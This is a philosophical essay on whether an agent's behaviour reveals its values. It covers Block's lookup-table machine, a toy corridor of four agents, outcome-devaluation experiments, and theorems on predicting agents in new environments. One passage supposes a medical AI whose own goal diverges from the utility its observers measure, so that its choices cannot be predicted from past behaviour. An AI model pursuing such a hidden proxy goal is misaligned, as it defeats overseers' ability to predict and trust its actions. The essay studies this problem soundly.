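Nobody could build the machine. Block starts from an old estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10^1500 possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because behaviorists claimed to define intelligence and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. He adds that the machine might even be physically possible if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, since a small space could then store an unlimited amount of information. His answer works against a definition, but someone who treats sensible conversation as good evidence of intelligence can ignore machines that couldn't exist. The complete table for the corridor has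 three rows, so the difficulty doesn't arise there.

In 1978, Dennett commented on an early version of the paper and suggested amending the definition to require that a system produce its sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. Block replies that this concedes his point, because the new condition restricts the internal process and so makes the definition psychologistic. He also thinks the condition is ambiguous. Some version of Block's machine might qualify if a system only has to postpone the explosion long enough to get through a test, while human beings might not qualify if it has to avoid the explosion altogether.

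### Two replies to Block

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behavior instead of its internal processes. He compares its answers to a poetic dialogue in which someone whispers the words to the speaker. If he is right, the example supports a form of behaviorism, and an intelligent speaker's internal processes could be chaotic as far as psychology is concerned. But Block stipulates that the machine's words are the same as an intelligent person's, so their behavior differs only if the source of the words counts as part of it, and nobody supplied the words to the machine that came about by accident.

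McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, challenges the verdict itself. Suppose cognitive scientists wrote a program that modeled Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to converse as she would for an hour. Anyone who thinks programs can have mental states should allow that this one might. McDermott then rewrites the program using the kind of steps compilers use to speed up software. Loop unrolling, for instance, turns a program that checks after every repetition whether to continue into a longer one that performs several repetitions between checks. Because the conversation is limited to an hour, enough of these steps turn the program into a gigantic series of if-then statements equivalent to Block's table. None of the steps changes what the program does, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which it would stop being intelligent. He concludes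 that if the original program has mental states, so does the table.

A compiler could do the same to the planner. The planner's map, rewards and discount never change, so the compiler could calculate in advance that the comparison in cell 2 is always 4 against 8.1 and replace the calculation with "go right." After two more replacements, the planner would be the table agent. In such a small case, it is easy to see that the program has lost the stored rewards, which an engineer could have edited. A compiler preserves a program's outputs for the same inputs, but not necessarily its response to a change in its memory, and functionalists care about both. The lack of a sharp boundary between the planner and the table doesn't make them functionally equivalent, since many small changes can add up to a large one.

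McDermott could answer that his table is much richer than one with three rows. Its place in the tree reflects everything the judge has said, so its replies can depend on new information. The 30,000-row table that covers every combination of meals from 0 to 99 also responds to changes in the amount of food. But suppose the agent gets tired of the food at the right end, and each unit counts for half as much as before. An engineer could make this change in the planner by editing one number, but would have to rewrite about 7,300 rows of the table, because no single item in it corresponds to how much the agent likes that food.

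Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare Block's machine to a person who can find square roots only by looking them up and so doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott objects that this treats one part of a computer, the part that reads the table, as the person, when the proper candidate for having a mind is the whole system. He also points out that a tree of possible conversations doesn't specify a mechanism, since a computer could get from one point in the tree to the next by elaborate reasoning. In reinforcement learning terms, the tree is a policy, and many implementations can produce it.

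McDermott also thinks the objection from Chisholm and Geach loses its force when an agent's life is short. If only finitely many things can happen to Aunt Bertha in her hour, one can define each of her mental states by a vast but finite list of statements about what she would do. In the corridor example, the list is short enough to write out, but it doesn't identify a desire, because wanting food, wanting light and disliking leftward steps all give the same three entries.

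### From intelligence to values

Block's argument is about intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all, and it needs some changes before it applies to valuing. Behaviorism is easier to refute for valuing than for intelligence. Wanting food can't be defined as the capacity to act like someone who wants food, because people who have just eaten have that capacity too. A behaviorist about values therefore has to define them as dispositions to behave, and the objection from Chisholm and Geach already rules out that definition.

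Showing that the table agent values nothing is harder than showing that it is unintelligent. Block calls his machine unintelligent because its processing lacks a richness that he doesn't try to define. But valuing may not require much richness. If a snail can want lettuce, then simple processing doesn't rule out having values. An argument that the table agent has no values therefore has to show that none of its states does what a value does.

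A value state should respond to news about outcomes, so the value of going to the food should fall when the agent hears that the food has spoiled. It should also combine with beliefs, so that the same value leads to different actions when the agent thinks the food is somewhere else. People also expect values to rank the options and to change as the agent learns. The four agents meet these conditions to different degrees.

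| Agent | Responds to news | Combines with beliefs | Ranks options | Changes with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table agent | No | No | No | No |
| Light-follower | No | No | Only by brightness | No |
| Stored-value agent | No | Barely | Yes | Yes, during training |
| Planner | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The stored-value agent has nowhere to record that a meal has shrunk. It would have to resume training, eat the smaller meal and let the lower figure spread back from cell 4 to the cells before it. Each of its numbers already has the layout of the corridor mixed into it, so the agent can combine them only with the fact of which cell it is in. The planner keeps its map and its rewards separate, so it can use new information about either immediately. But it doesn't learn, and whoever wrote the figures 10 and 4 into its memory decided once and for all what would count as good.

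If all four conditions are necessary, no agent in the corridor has a value state. That seems too strict, since a person whose tastes never changed would still have tastes. If a state needs to meet only most of the conditions, the planner has the best claim, and the stored-value agent is a borderline case. The table agent fails however one weighs the conditions. The light-follower ranks its two options by brightness, so at most it values light.

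The planner's values might be the rewards it stores or the totals it computes from them, called Q values. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, says these correspond loosely to intrinsic and instrumental value. Ordering an ice cream has a high Q value because it leads to eating one, although the order itself brings little reward. The stored-value agent has only instrumental values in this sense, because it keeps no separate record of rewards.

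### Martians and other planners

Psychologism could become a prejudice in favor of minds built like ours. To guard against this, Block imagines Martians who behave just as we do, trade with us and write for our journals, but turn out to have very different psychological mechanisms. The difference is like that between a machine that applies inference rules directly to English sentences and one that first translates each sentence into a language that makes its logic plain. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that the Martians are intelligent. His argument allows many kinds of processing to produce intelligence, and requires only that some kinds, such as looking up whole conversations, don't.

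By the same reasoning, different planners can share a value function. The planner in the corridor computes values in repeated sweeps. Another could list the direct route to each end, discount the meal there and take the better route. Both would arrive at 8.1, 9 and 10, and both would change direction in the same cases if an engineer altered the amounts of food. A functionalist who defines a value by its effects on choice would therefore attribute the same values to both planners and treat their difference as one of mechanism, like the difference between us and the Martians.

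Even so, some of the two planners' numbers differ. In cell 3, the first assigns 7.29 to stepping left because its calculation includes the option of turning back toward the larger meal. The second assigns 3.6 because its calculation includes only the direct route to the smaller one. Whether they count as having the same values therefore depends on how finely we define the causal role. They do if the definition mentions only the best available total, but not if it includes how much the agent would mind being forced to take one step left.

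A value's causal role may also leave open what it is the value of. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, discusses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that a state counts as a belief because of how it interacts with the agent's senses, its actions and the rest of its mind, but that the belief's content depends mainly on its causal link to the property in the world that it stands for. Dennett replies that explaining content by functional role was the main attraction of functionalism. If the same distinction holds for values, the planner's figure of 10 could count as a value because of how the planner uses it, but that use wouldn't determine whether it is the value of food or of being in cell 5.

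### Explicit and inexplicit values

A chess programmer once told Dennett that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helped predict the program's play, because an opponent could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. But nothing in the program represented this preference. If a chess program can have such a preference without storing it, perhaps the lookup table agent can too.

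Fodor would have said no, because he held that a desire explains an action only if an internal state with the right content helped to cause it. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, quotes Fodor's slogan, "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation." Fodor compares looser uses of the word "desire" to calling all sorts of impure liquids "water." Chandler takes a definition of explicit representation from Dennett: the relevant part of the system must contain a physical string or object that has a meaning, along with a mechanism for reading it. By this standard, the planner has explicit rewards, the stored-value agent has explicit Q values, and the table agent has explicit actions but no explicit values.

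*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) shows that a system can carry information it doesn't store. For example, a repair program might test the capacitors only after confirming that the power supply works. The fact that the power supply works is then implicit in the stage the program has reached. A chess program could come to favor its queen in a similar way. Suppose it considers the lowest-ranked pieces first and turns to the queen only when they have no sufficiently aggressive move. Few moves are aggressive at the start of a game, so it turns to the queen too soon.

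Information can also depend on the environment. Cummins could direct a visitor to his house by counting turns and mentioning a blue station wagon parked across the street, without stating where the house is. The directions work only in the right town and while the car is there. The light-follower's rule depends on its lamp in the same way.

The chess program might instead contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen." Cummins denies that the program would then believe it should deploy the queen early. In his view, it would execute the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. He holds that a belief must be available as a premise in reasoning and open to revision by evidence.

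Cummins makes a related point about people who repair appliances. A novice who believes that an unplugged machine won't start can infer that checking the plug makes sense. An expert has stored the rule "if it won't start, check the plug", so doesn't need to infer it. Cummins holds that the two know different things, not the same thing in two formats. The planner resembles the novice because it works out what to do from facts about the corridor. The table agent resembles the expert because it has stored what to do, but nothing in it represents why.

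Even the planner's values are only partly explicit. It stores the figures 10 and 4, but nothing in its memory represents the fact that more is better. That preference lies in the instruction to choose the larger total, which the planner follows without representing it. If the instruction were to choose the smaller total, higher figures would mark worse outcomes. Adding the sentence "more is better" to its memory wouldn't make its values fully explicit, because the planner would need a further instruction to act on the sentence. Fodor's requirement may be reasonable for the things an agent values, but it can't apply to everything that makes a number function as a value.

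Chandler argues that some desires don't require any internal token. An organism tacitly desires an outcome if one of its traits has the function of bringing the outcome about, even though no desire-like state inside it triggers the behavior. Some fungi, for example, form a loop that strangles a roundworm when the worm rubs against them, and we naturally say that the fungus wants to eat the worm. Planets don't want to obey Kepler's laws, because their motion has no function. On this account, the table agent tacitly desires food if someone built it to collect food, but an identical table that came together by chance desires nothing.

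Chandler also applies the account to the queen, where it fits poorly. In the version where the program turns to its queen too soon, its designer didn't intend this side effect, so bringing the queen out early isn't the behavior's function. The case illustrates a general difficulty with inferring values from function. Tacit desires depend on what a system was built to achieve, while predictions of its behavior depend on what it reliably does, and the two can differ.

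### Values in how an agent divides its options

Aronowitz argues that we can find values in an agent's state space, the manageable set of states and actions into which it divides the world before comparing options. Most theories treat this division as purely descriptive. One of her examples is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist who rejects the rule against mixing meat and dairy. When Masha plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than, say, "spicy or mild?", and this can change what she eats. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly values her old way of life, even though her conscious opinions and feelings are secular.

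Aronowitz opposes the view that an agent's values are its reward signal. Defenders of that view could say that a state space merely reflects what the agent values, and she accepts this for some artificial agents. An engineer who builds a robot to escape from hedge mazes starts with a reward for getting out, then picks the way of dividing the maze into states that yields the most reward for the least computation. A robot that trims the hedges needs to register their height, while one that only walks through needs only a floor plan. In each case the reward explains the division, so the division adds nothing to the robot's values.

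People differ because their ways of dividing the world have other sources. In one experiment that Aronowitz cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers, whose language tends to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, were more likely to mark a new event at the turn. It would also take a lot of effort to revise all of these divisions after every change of values, so old ones tend to persist. Aronowitz infers that the divisions are part of what a person values. Masha could resolve a conflict between her two sets of values by changing either one.

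The experiment supports the claim that people's divisions don't simply follow from their current rewards. It doesn't show that the divisions are values, since people can mark a turn as a new event without caring about turns. Aronowitz also says she knows of no study that tests whether past values survive as Masha's are supposed to. And a division shows what an agent attends to, but not which side it prefers. Someone who always asks "meat or dairy?" might be devout or rebellious, or might just have learned to cook from a parent who kept the rules.

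The agents in the corridor are like the maze robot, because someone chose the five cells to suit the task. But suppose the stored-value agent had previously been trained in a corridor where a bell warned of electric shocks, and still keeps separate entries for each cell with and without the bell. The shocks have stopped, and further training has made each pair of entries equal. The agent walks right like the others and assigns the same numbers to the same steps, but its memory still distinguishes states by a danger that no longer exists. On Aronowitz's view, this agent might have a value that the others lack, and neither its behavior nor its Q values would reveal it.

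### Intention without a model

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, defend a more generous view of agents that don't plan. A model-free agent, like the stored-value agent, learns by trial and error without a world model. Once training ends, it looks up what to do. Ashton and Franklin compare this to System 1, Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking, as opposed to the slow, effortful thinking of System 2. They acknowledge that psychologists dispute whether the mind has two such systems, so the comparison alone doesn't establish much.

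Ashton and Franklin mainly argue that intention doesn't require planning. People do many things intentionally out of habit, and philosophers of action such as Donald Davidson have denied that every intentional act follows deliberation. Ashton and Franklin also use the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's definition, under which a person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want the result, believe that the action might bring it about and act because of that belief. This definition doesn't include planning. The reward function supplies something like the desire, and training supplies something like the belief, because actions that led to the result became more likely.

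Ashton and Franklin concede that they may be stretching the word "belief," since an agent without a model can't predict what its action will do. Attributing a desire to the agent is also questionable, because a reward function shows what the trainer scored, and treating it as the agent's own desire assumes part of what they need to prove.

They find a possible way around the problem in another of Duff's ideas, that people intend a result if they would consider their action a failure without it. For an agent with a value function, the test could be whether it is disappointed when the result doesn't occur. Ashton and Franklin don't work out the details, but Q-learning provides a natural measure. If the stored-value agent stepped from cell 4 into cell 5 and found no food, the outcome would fall short of its estimate by 10, and the learning rule would lower the estimate. Once training stops,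 the agent no longer compares outcomes with its estimates, so it would not register the missing food.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that we may be able to call such agents intentional only when we consider them together with the environment that trained them. Intention would then depend partly on history. Some model-free methods adjust the actions directly and store no values, so they could produce exactly the three rows of the table agent. The agent would then have an intention to reach the food if training produced its rows, but not if coin tosses did. A functionalist who looks only at present causal roles would treat the two tables alike and find no value state in either.

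## Tests that change the reward or the environment

An experimenter can look for a value state without examining the agent's internals by changing something the state should respond to and watching what the agent does. Suppose the experimenter cuts the right-hand meal in the corridor from 10 to 1, leaves the left-hand meal at 4 and announces the change to all four agents. Only the planner can use the announcement, by replacing the 10 in its reward function with a 1 and recomputing. Even from cell 4, the left-hand meal three steps away is worth 0.81 × 4 = 3.24, against 1 for the meal next door, so the planner turns around. Its values for cells 2, 3 and 4 are now 4, 3.6 and 3.24. The table agent has no row for announcements and keeps walking right, which now earns it 0.81, 0.9 and 1 from those cells. The light-follower also keeps walking right, because the lamp is still there.

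The stored-value agent goes right too, until it relearns. If it resumes learning with α = 0.5 and always takes the action with the higher entry, eating the smaller meal once lowers its entry for stepping right in cell 4 from 10 to 5.5, below the 8.1 stored for stepping left. The next time it starts in cell 4 it steps left, but in cell 3 it turns right again because its entry for stepping right there is still 9. It goes up and down the corridor for more than a dozen steps without eating while the outdated entries fall. In the end it walks left from every cell, like the planner.

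If the experimenter restores the original agents and meals and then moves only the lamp to the left end, the light-follower walks left and the other three walk right.

| Agent | On hearing that the right-hand meal is now 1 | After many more walks with the smaller meal, learning switched on | With the original meals and the lamp on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table agent | Right | Right | Right |
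| Light-follower | Right | Right | Left |
| Stored-value agent | Right | Left | Right |
| Planner | Left | Left | Right |

No two rows of the table are the same, so these changes are enough to tell the four agents apart. But they don't show whether the planner wants the food or the reward, because cutting the meal reduces both. The timing of the test also matters, because an experimenter who looked only after many walks would see the stored-value agent and the planner doing the same thing.

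### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists have used a test like this on animals since about 1980. They train a rat to press a lever for food. Then they make the food unattractive, either by feeding the rat until it is full or by injecting it after it eats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. They then let the rat press the lever but give it no food. As Nelson (2006) explains in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, withholding the food ensures that the test measures what the rat has already learned. If pressing produced the unattractive food, any trial-and-error learner would soon stop. When no food comes, a rat has a reason to press less only if it combines two facts it learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad.

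Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the other they alternated within each session. The experimental group then acquired an aversion to the food it had worked for, and the control group to the free food. Because both groups had learned to dislike one of the foods, a general loss of appetite couldn't explain a difference between them. In both experiments, the experimental group pressed less than the control group. A later test in which pressing produced food again confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

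These rats had not trained for long. According to Nelson, they earned 50 rewards at one per press and another 50 at an average of one per nine presses. The result counted against an old theory that a reward only strengthens the connection between a situation and a response. Under that theory, a trained rat is like the table agent, because the reward determines the row's contents but isn't one of them.

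But longer training seemed to make rats more like the table agent. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 rewards with rats that had earned 500, at one per press. After the food became nauseating, he tested the rats without food. Those with 100 rewards pressed less than a control group, while those with 500 pressed about as much as their own control group. When pressing produced food again, both groups with an aversion pressed less, so the heavily trained rats did dislike the food, even though this hadn't reduced their pressing in the first test. Psychologists call such persistent pressing a habit. The test doesn't establish which kind of habit it is, because a rat that stored only responses and a rat that stored out-of-date values would both keep pressing.

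A companion test changes what an action does instead of what the food is worth. In 1998, Dickinson and colleagues trained rats on two levers, then delivered sugar solution at random times, but pressing one of the levers now delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 rewards on each lever learned to leave the delaying lever alone, while rats that had earned 360 kept pressing it.

In some experiments, practice did not produce habits. Colwill and Rescorla trained each rat on several responses and rewards, and even well-practiced responses remained sensitive to devaluation. The reward schedule also seems to matter. On a ratio schedule, more presses bring more food, but on an interval schedule food becomes available only after some time has passed, so extra presses achieve little. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) found that rats trained on ratio schedules reacted to devaluation, while rats trained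 on interval schedules did not. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found that the influence of the goal appeared to grow with practice.

### When an agent fails the test

A rat that keeps working for a devalued food may not yet know that the food is worse. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. Half the rats received lithium chloride, which causes sickness, immediately afterward. The others received it six hours later, too late to associate the sickness with the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats given the immediate injection performed the second action less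 than the other rats did, but the first just as much.

In a second experiment, all the rats fell ill right after training, and some then tasted the sugar again before the test. Those rats also performed the first action less. Balleine and colleagues conclude that a rat has to experience the sugar as unpleasant before its new value can affect actions further from the reward. So a planner can fail a devaluation test because its reward function still contains the old value. The extra taste would not have reduced the first action in a stored-value agent, which would have had to repeat the whole sequence to lower the value stored for that action.

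Researchers disagree about a similar problem in experiments on people. Tricomi and colleagues had people press keys for two snacks and then eat one of them until they wanted no more of it. Afterward, people with one day of training pressed less for that snack, but people with three days didn't. Three later studies failed to reproduce the difference. In two of them, by Pool and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues, most people in both groups hardly changed their behavior, and both teams concluded that a single day of training had been enough to create a habit.

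Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the experiment with 107 students and paid them in money. Pressing the right key earned pictures of diamonds or gold bars, which were worth the same amount. Fifty-five students practiced for two blocks on one day, and 52 practiced for twelve blocks over three days. The students then got a message that gold would now cost them money, and they went back to pressing keys with no rewards shown.

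Both groups pressed much less for gold, and the amount of practice made no significant difference. Clustering put 71 students in a group that adjusted strongly and 36 in a group that adjusted less. The first cluster included 31 of the 55 students with little practice and 40 of the 52 with more, the opposite of what one would expect if practice produced habits. Students who still rated gold as fairly pleasant tended to adjust less, with a rank correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalyzed the two snack experiments and found that people tended to adjust less if their liking for the snack had fallen less, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28.

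These correlations are modest, so failed devaluation probably explains only some of the apparent habits. An explicit warning about money may also encourage people to think about what they are doing, which would hide a habit. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* raises this worry about similar experiments that also found no effect of long practice. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports the same negative result from the companion test. In its three experiments, pressing a key began to make a reward less likely instead of more likely, and people with three days of practice cut back as much as people with less.

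### New combinations of familiar parts

People who estimate positions or choose between risky options often come close to the best possible performance, but they may have learned the right response to each situation through practice with feedback instead of calculating it. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, proposed a stricter test called Bayesian transfer. The ideal calculation has three separate ingredients. The prior is what one knows about the possibilities beforehand, the likelihood is how strongly the present evidence favors each of them, and the gain is the value of each outcome. People practice two tasks thoroughly and then face a task that combines ingredients from both. Someone who keeps the ingredients separate can do well immediately, while someone who has memorized responses has to start learning again.

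A corridor version could test the agents on a new combination of a familiar map and familiar meals. The agents would practice in the usual corridor with the left-hand meal raised to 7.5, and in a corridor with one extra cell on the right and the left-hand meal at 4. The right-hand meal is 10 in both. From cell 2 it is worth 8.1 in the usual corridor and 7.29 in the longer one, so going right is best in both. The test would then put the left-hand meal of 7.5 in the longer corridor. The planner would compare 7.29 with 7.5 and turn left on its first attempt, although going left was never the best choice during practice.

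An experiment in *Are we really Bayesian?* tested people this way. Five dots on a screen represented the splashes from a coin thrown into a pond, and people moved a net to where they thought the coin was. Some throwers were more accurate than others. People learned this during practice, when the screen showed where each coin had landed. In the transfer phase, they saw only a running score.

The best guess is a compromise between the center of the splashes and the thrower's usual spot. If σ_p is the spread of the thrower's coins and σ_s is the typical error in judging a coin's position from the splashes, the splashes should get the weight

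w = σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_s²).

The throwers had spreads of 0.025 and 0.085. If σ_s were 0.05, the splashes should get a weight of 0.2 for the accurate thrower and 0.74 for the less accurate one. If more scattered splashes raised σ_s to 0.1, the weights should fall to 0.06 and 0.42. Someone who had only memorized the first two weights would have no weights stored for the more scattered splashes. *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* explains that, in a similar experiment, an observer who uses probabilities should rely less on a new, noisier kind of evidence right away, whereas an observer with a lookup table would adjust only after a lot of feedback.

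In the coin experiment, people transferred their knowledge less well than the ideal calculation requires. This is evidence against their using the full calculation, but it doesn't establish that they use a table, because a rough rule such as "trust scattered splashes less" would also produce partial transfer. Such a rule would be a heuristic like the light-follower's.

### A network that keeps its old choice

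Changing the payoffs can also distinguish two neural networks that make the same choices at first. Suppose a network with no input picks one of two arms on a slot machine. The left arm pays 1 and the right arm pays nothing. Training makes rewarded choices more likely until the network always picks left. If an engineer then stops the training and swaps the payoffs, the network keeps picking left indefinitely, because it receives no information about its rewards.

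The engineer could use the same training method on a recurrent network, which has a memory, and give it its past choices and rewards as input. If the payoffs swap occasionally during training, the network can learn to detect these swaps. After training, when its weights are fixed, it responds to a swap by picking the wrong arm a few times and then switching to the other. So a training method that has no world model can still produce a network that adapts as if it had one.

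An agent can reasonably make several wrong picks after the payoffs swap. Suppose the good arm, initially the left one, pays 80 percent of the time and the bad arm 20 percent, and the initial odds are 99 to 1 against a recent swap. A miss on the left arm is four times as likely if the payoffs have swapped. After three misses in a row, the odds are still 99 to 64 against a swap, but after a fourth they are 256 to 99 in favor.

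However, a network could behave almost identically by following the rule "change arms after four misses in a row", without representing any odds. The network's quick recovery shows that past rewards affect its choices, but not whether it estimates what each arm is worth.

### Predicting an agent in an unseen environment

Sometimes nobody can run the test in advance, because the new situation is dangerous or hasn't come up. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can infer from behavior in a familiar environment. The paper assumes that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world, whatever its internal workings. It also assumes that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the familiar environment, and that the agent always takes the decision with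 the highest expected utility according to its model, including in the new environment. The observer sees the agent's decisions, their effects and the resulting utility, which is on a scale from 0 to 1.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Forty percent of patients naturally have a certain blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half of them. The question is which treatment the AI will choose for patients who also take a second drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to that level.

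The observer knows only what happens to the 40 percent. Nobody has seen the effect of either treatment on the other 60 percent at the new blood pressure, so the AI might believe anything about it. As far as the observer can tell, the AI may expect treatment 1 to work for anywhere between 40 and 100 percent of all patients, and treatment 0 for between 20 and 80 percent. The AI's preference for treatment 1, measured as the difference in expected utility, lies somewhere between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. This range includes both negative and positive values, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit all the observations. Treatment 1 is better in one model, by 0.8 to 0.2, and treatment 0 is better in the other, by 0.8 to 0.4.

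Their first theorem generalizes this reasoning. Suppose the change fixes some variable at the value z, and the agent has no other information about the case. The observer can rule out a decision d* exactly when some other decision d satisfies

E_d[Y | z] P_d(z) > E_d*[Y | z] P_d*(z) + 1 − P_d*(z).

Here Y is the utility, P_d(z) is how often z occurred under decision d in the familiar environment, and E_d[Y | z] is the average utility in those cases. The left side is the worst that d could do in the new environment, and the right side is the best that d* could do. The more common z was before, the narrower the bounds. If 90 percent of patients had naturally had the new blood pressure, with the treatments working as before, treatment 1 would have a worst case of 0.9 and treatment 0 a best case of 0.55, so the observer could be sure the AI would choose treatment 1.

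Watching an agent that is grounded in several environments narrows the bounds further, just as it helps to recover a reward. Weaker assumptions widen the bounds. If the AI's beliefs about the familiar environment can be off by a total of 0.1 in probability, its preference for treatment 1 could be as low as −0.55. If the agent knows that something has changed but the observer has no information about how, the agent's old behavior rules out nothing.

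The agent may also care about something other than the utility the observer measures. Suppose the AI has its own idea of a healthy patient, and when the official measure indicates health, the AI's idea agrees at least 90 percent of the time. The lower bound is −0.64. If the observer assumes nothing about how the two are related, the bound is −1, the same as if the observer had seen nothing. For the same reason, an observer who assumes that the agent in the corridor wants food will predict the light-follower badly.

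The bounds apply only to agents that keep choosing well in the new environment, and good behavior in the old one doesn't establish that they will. The table agent is optimal in the original corridor but still goes right once the experimenter cuts the meal, which no theorem about utility maximizers predicts. The observer also needs evidence about every decision, so the agent must have tried them all. The four walkers never step left, so their behavior alone doesn't provide this evidence.

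### The same behavior over which situations?

All these tests are behavioral, so a big enough table can pass them. The 30,000-row table that covers every combination of meals already turns left when the right-hand meal is 1. More rows could handle a longer corridor, and a table indexed by past rewards could copy the network that changes arms. Each new thing that can vary multiplies the number of rows, but someone could still write a table that passes any finite list of tests.

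A claim that two agents behave the same is therefore incomplete unless it states which situations it covers. With the food and the lamp in their original places, the four agents have the same policy over the three cells. If a situation also includes what the experimenter has announced about the food, the planner's policy differs from the other three. If it includes the position of the lamp, the light-follower's policy differs too. If it includes what the agent has eaten since the change, the stored-value agent's policy also differs.

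A test is more informative if the experimenter chooses it after the agent is finished and the agent's maker could not have anticipated it. If the agent is a lookup table, its maker could then have filled in the relevant row correctly only by luck. A row filled in by coin toss passes a left-or-right test half the time, but ten such rows all pass only about once in a thousand tries.

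## Whether broad competence rules out a lookup table

A table can pass any finite list of tests, but the number of entries it needs quickly becomes impractical. Suppose the corridor has 100 cells and any combination of them can hold food. There are 2^100 ways to place the food and 100 positions for the agent, so a complete table has about 100 × 2^100 entries, or 1.3 × 10^32. At one silicon atom per entry, it would weigh about 6,000 tonnes. The planner's program hardly changes. It reads where the food is, sweeps over 100 cells instead of three and takes the better step.

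Block's argument required only that the table be logically possible. If the question is what a competent agent probably contains, the table's size is evidence against it, but not evidence for a planner. If all the food is equally good and eating still ends the episode, the best policy is to walk to the nearest food. A program that does this is even shorter than the planner, and it compares two distances without representing rewards, discounts or values.

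### Program length

An observer who knows how long the agent's program is can turn the point about size into a proof. Suppose the agent moves correctly in k different situations, half of which call for a step left. A table needs an entry for each situation and another for each answer, which makes m = 2k entries. The most economical code spends log₂(m/nᵢ) bits on a string that fills nᵢ of the m entries, so the table takes up at least

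Σ nᵢ log₂(m/nᵢ) = k(log₂ k + 3) bits.

This comes to more than a million bits after about 53,500 correct moves. If the agent's whole program is only a million bits long, it can't be a table of this kind. An engineer could save space by using a row's position to identify its situation, so each row holds a single bit. The program would then have room for a million rows, but a tester who picks at random among 10^32 situations would almost never pick one that has a row.

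The proof has two limits. The program might follow a different rule that agrees with the right one in every situation tested. Also, the program's length is a fact about the agent's internals, so the conclusion doesn't rest on behavior alone.

A more serious objection is that tables and computations form a spectrum. A program could measure the distance to the nearest food on each side, then look up that pair of distances in a table of at most 10,000 rows. It would handle all 10^32 situations. This does not seem to be a pure table, which has a separate row for each situation. Here one row serves an enormous number of situations, because measuring the distances has already discarded everything irrelevant. But most real programs are mixtures of this sort, so it is more useful to ask what a program computes before it looks anything up, such as the distances in this example.

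### Garrabrant's conjecture

The *Agent-Structure Problem*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, concerns whether systems that behave like agents must also have the internal structure of agents, which usually includes some kind of search. Scott Garrabrant raised the question on the forum in August 2019. His conjecture is that if a program behaves like an agent, there is agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history or in the process that brought it to our attention. A giant lookup table does not directly refute this, because the architecture could lie outside the table. Garrabrant tentatively defined such an architecture as a world model, a goal and a search for an output that the model predicts will achieve the goal.

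The table for the long corridor contains no search, but its author presumably used a planner or something like one to fill it in, because coin tosses would get every entry right with a probability of about one in 2^(10^32). The clause about our attention deals with a different case, in which a short program prints every possible table, including the right one, without searching. Finding the right table among the others would still take a search. Garrabrant also wanted the definition to cover evolution, which would account for a wasp that repeats a fixed routine whenever it meets the same stimulus.

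Nobody has proved the conjecture, partly because its terms are vague. Defining agent-like behavior as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce would make it true but trivial. Garrabrant doubted that any definition would make it both true and useful. Even if the conjecture were true, it would imply only that there was a goal somewhere in the table's causal history, perhaps in the person who filled in the rows, and not that the table itself contains a value function.

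### How much of the world one policy contains

Researchers have made more progress on the narrower question of whether competence requires a world model. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much an optimal policy reveals about an environment with n states and m actions. An observer who initially considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment by learning which deterministic policy is best for a given reward. This holds for any reward that is not the same in every state.

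The proof relies on symmetry. There are m^n deterministic policies. For any two of them, swapping the effects of their actions wherever they choose differently turns every environment where one policy is optimal into an environment where the other is. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the environments, so learning which one is optimal narrows the possible environments to one part in m^n.

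With five states and two actions, the policy conveys five bits, while a full description of the environment takes 40 independent probabilities. Writing the policy down as a table also takes exactly five bits, so a table of optimal moves carries as much information about the world as any other agent with the same policy. Harwood and colleagues say their result does not establish what form a world model takes inside an agent.

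### Agents that can pursue many goals

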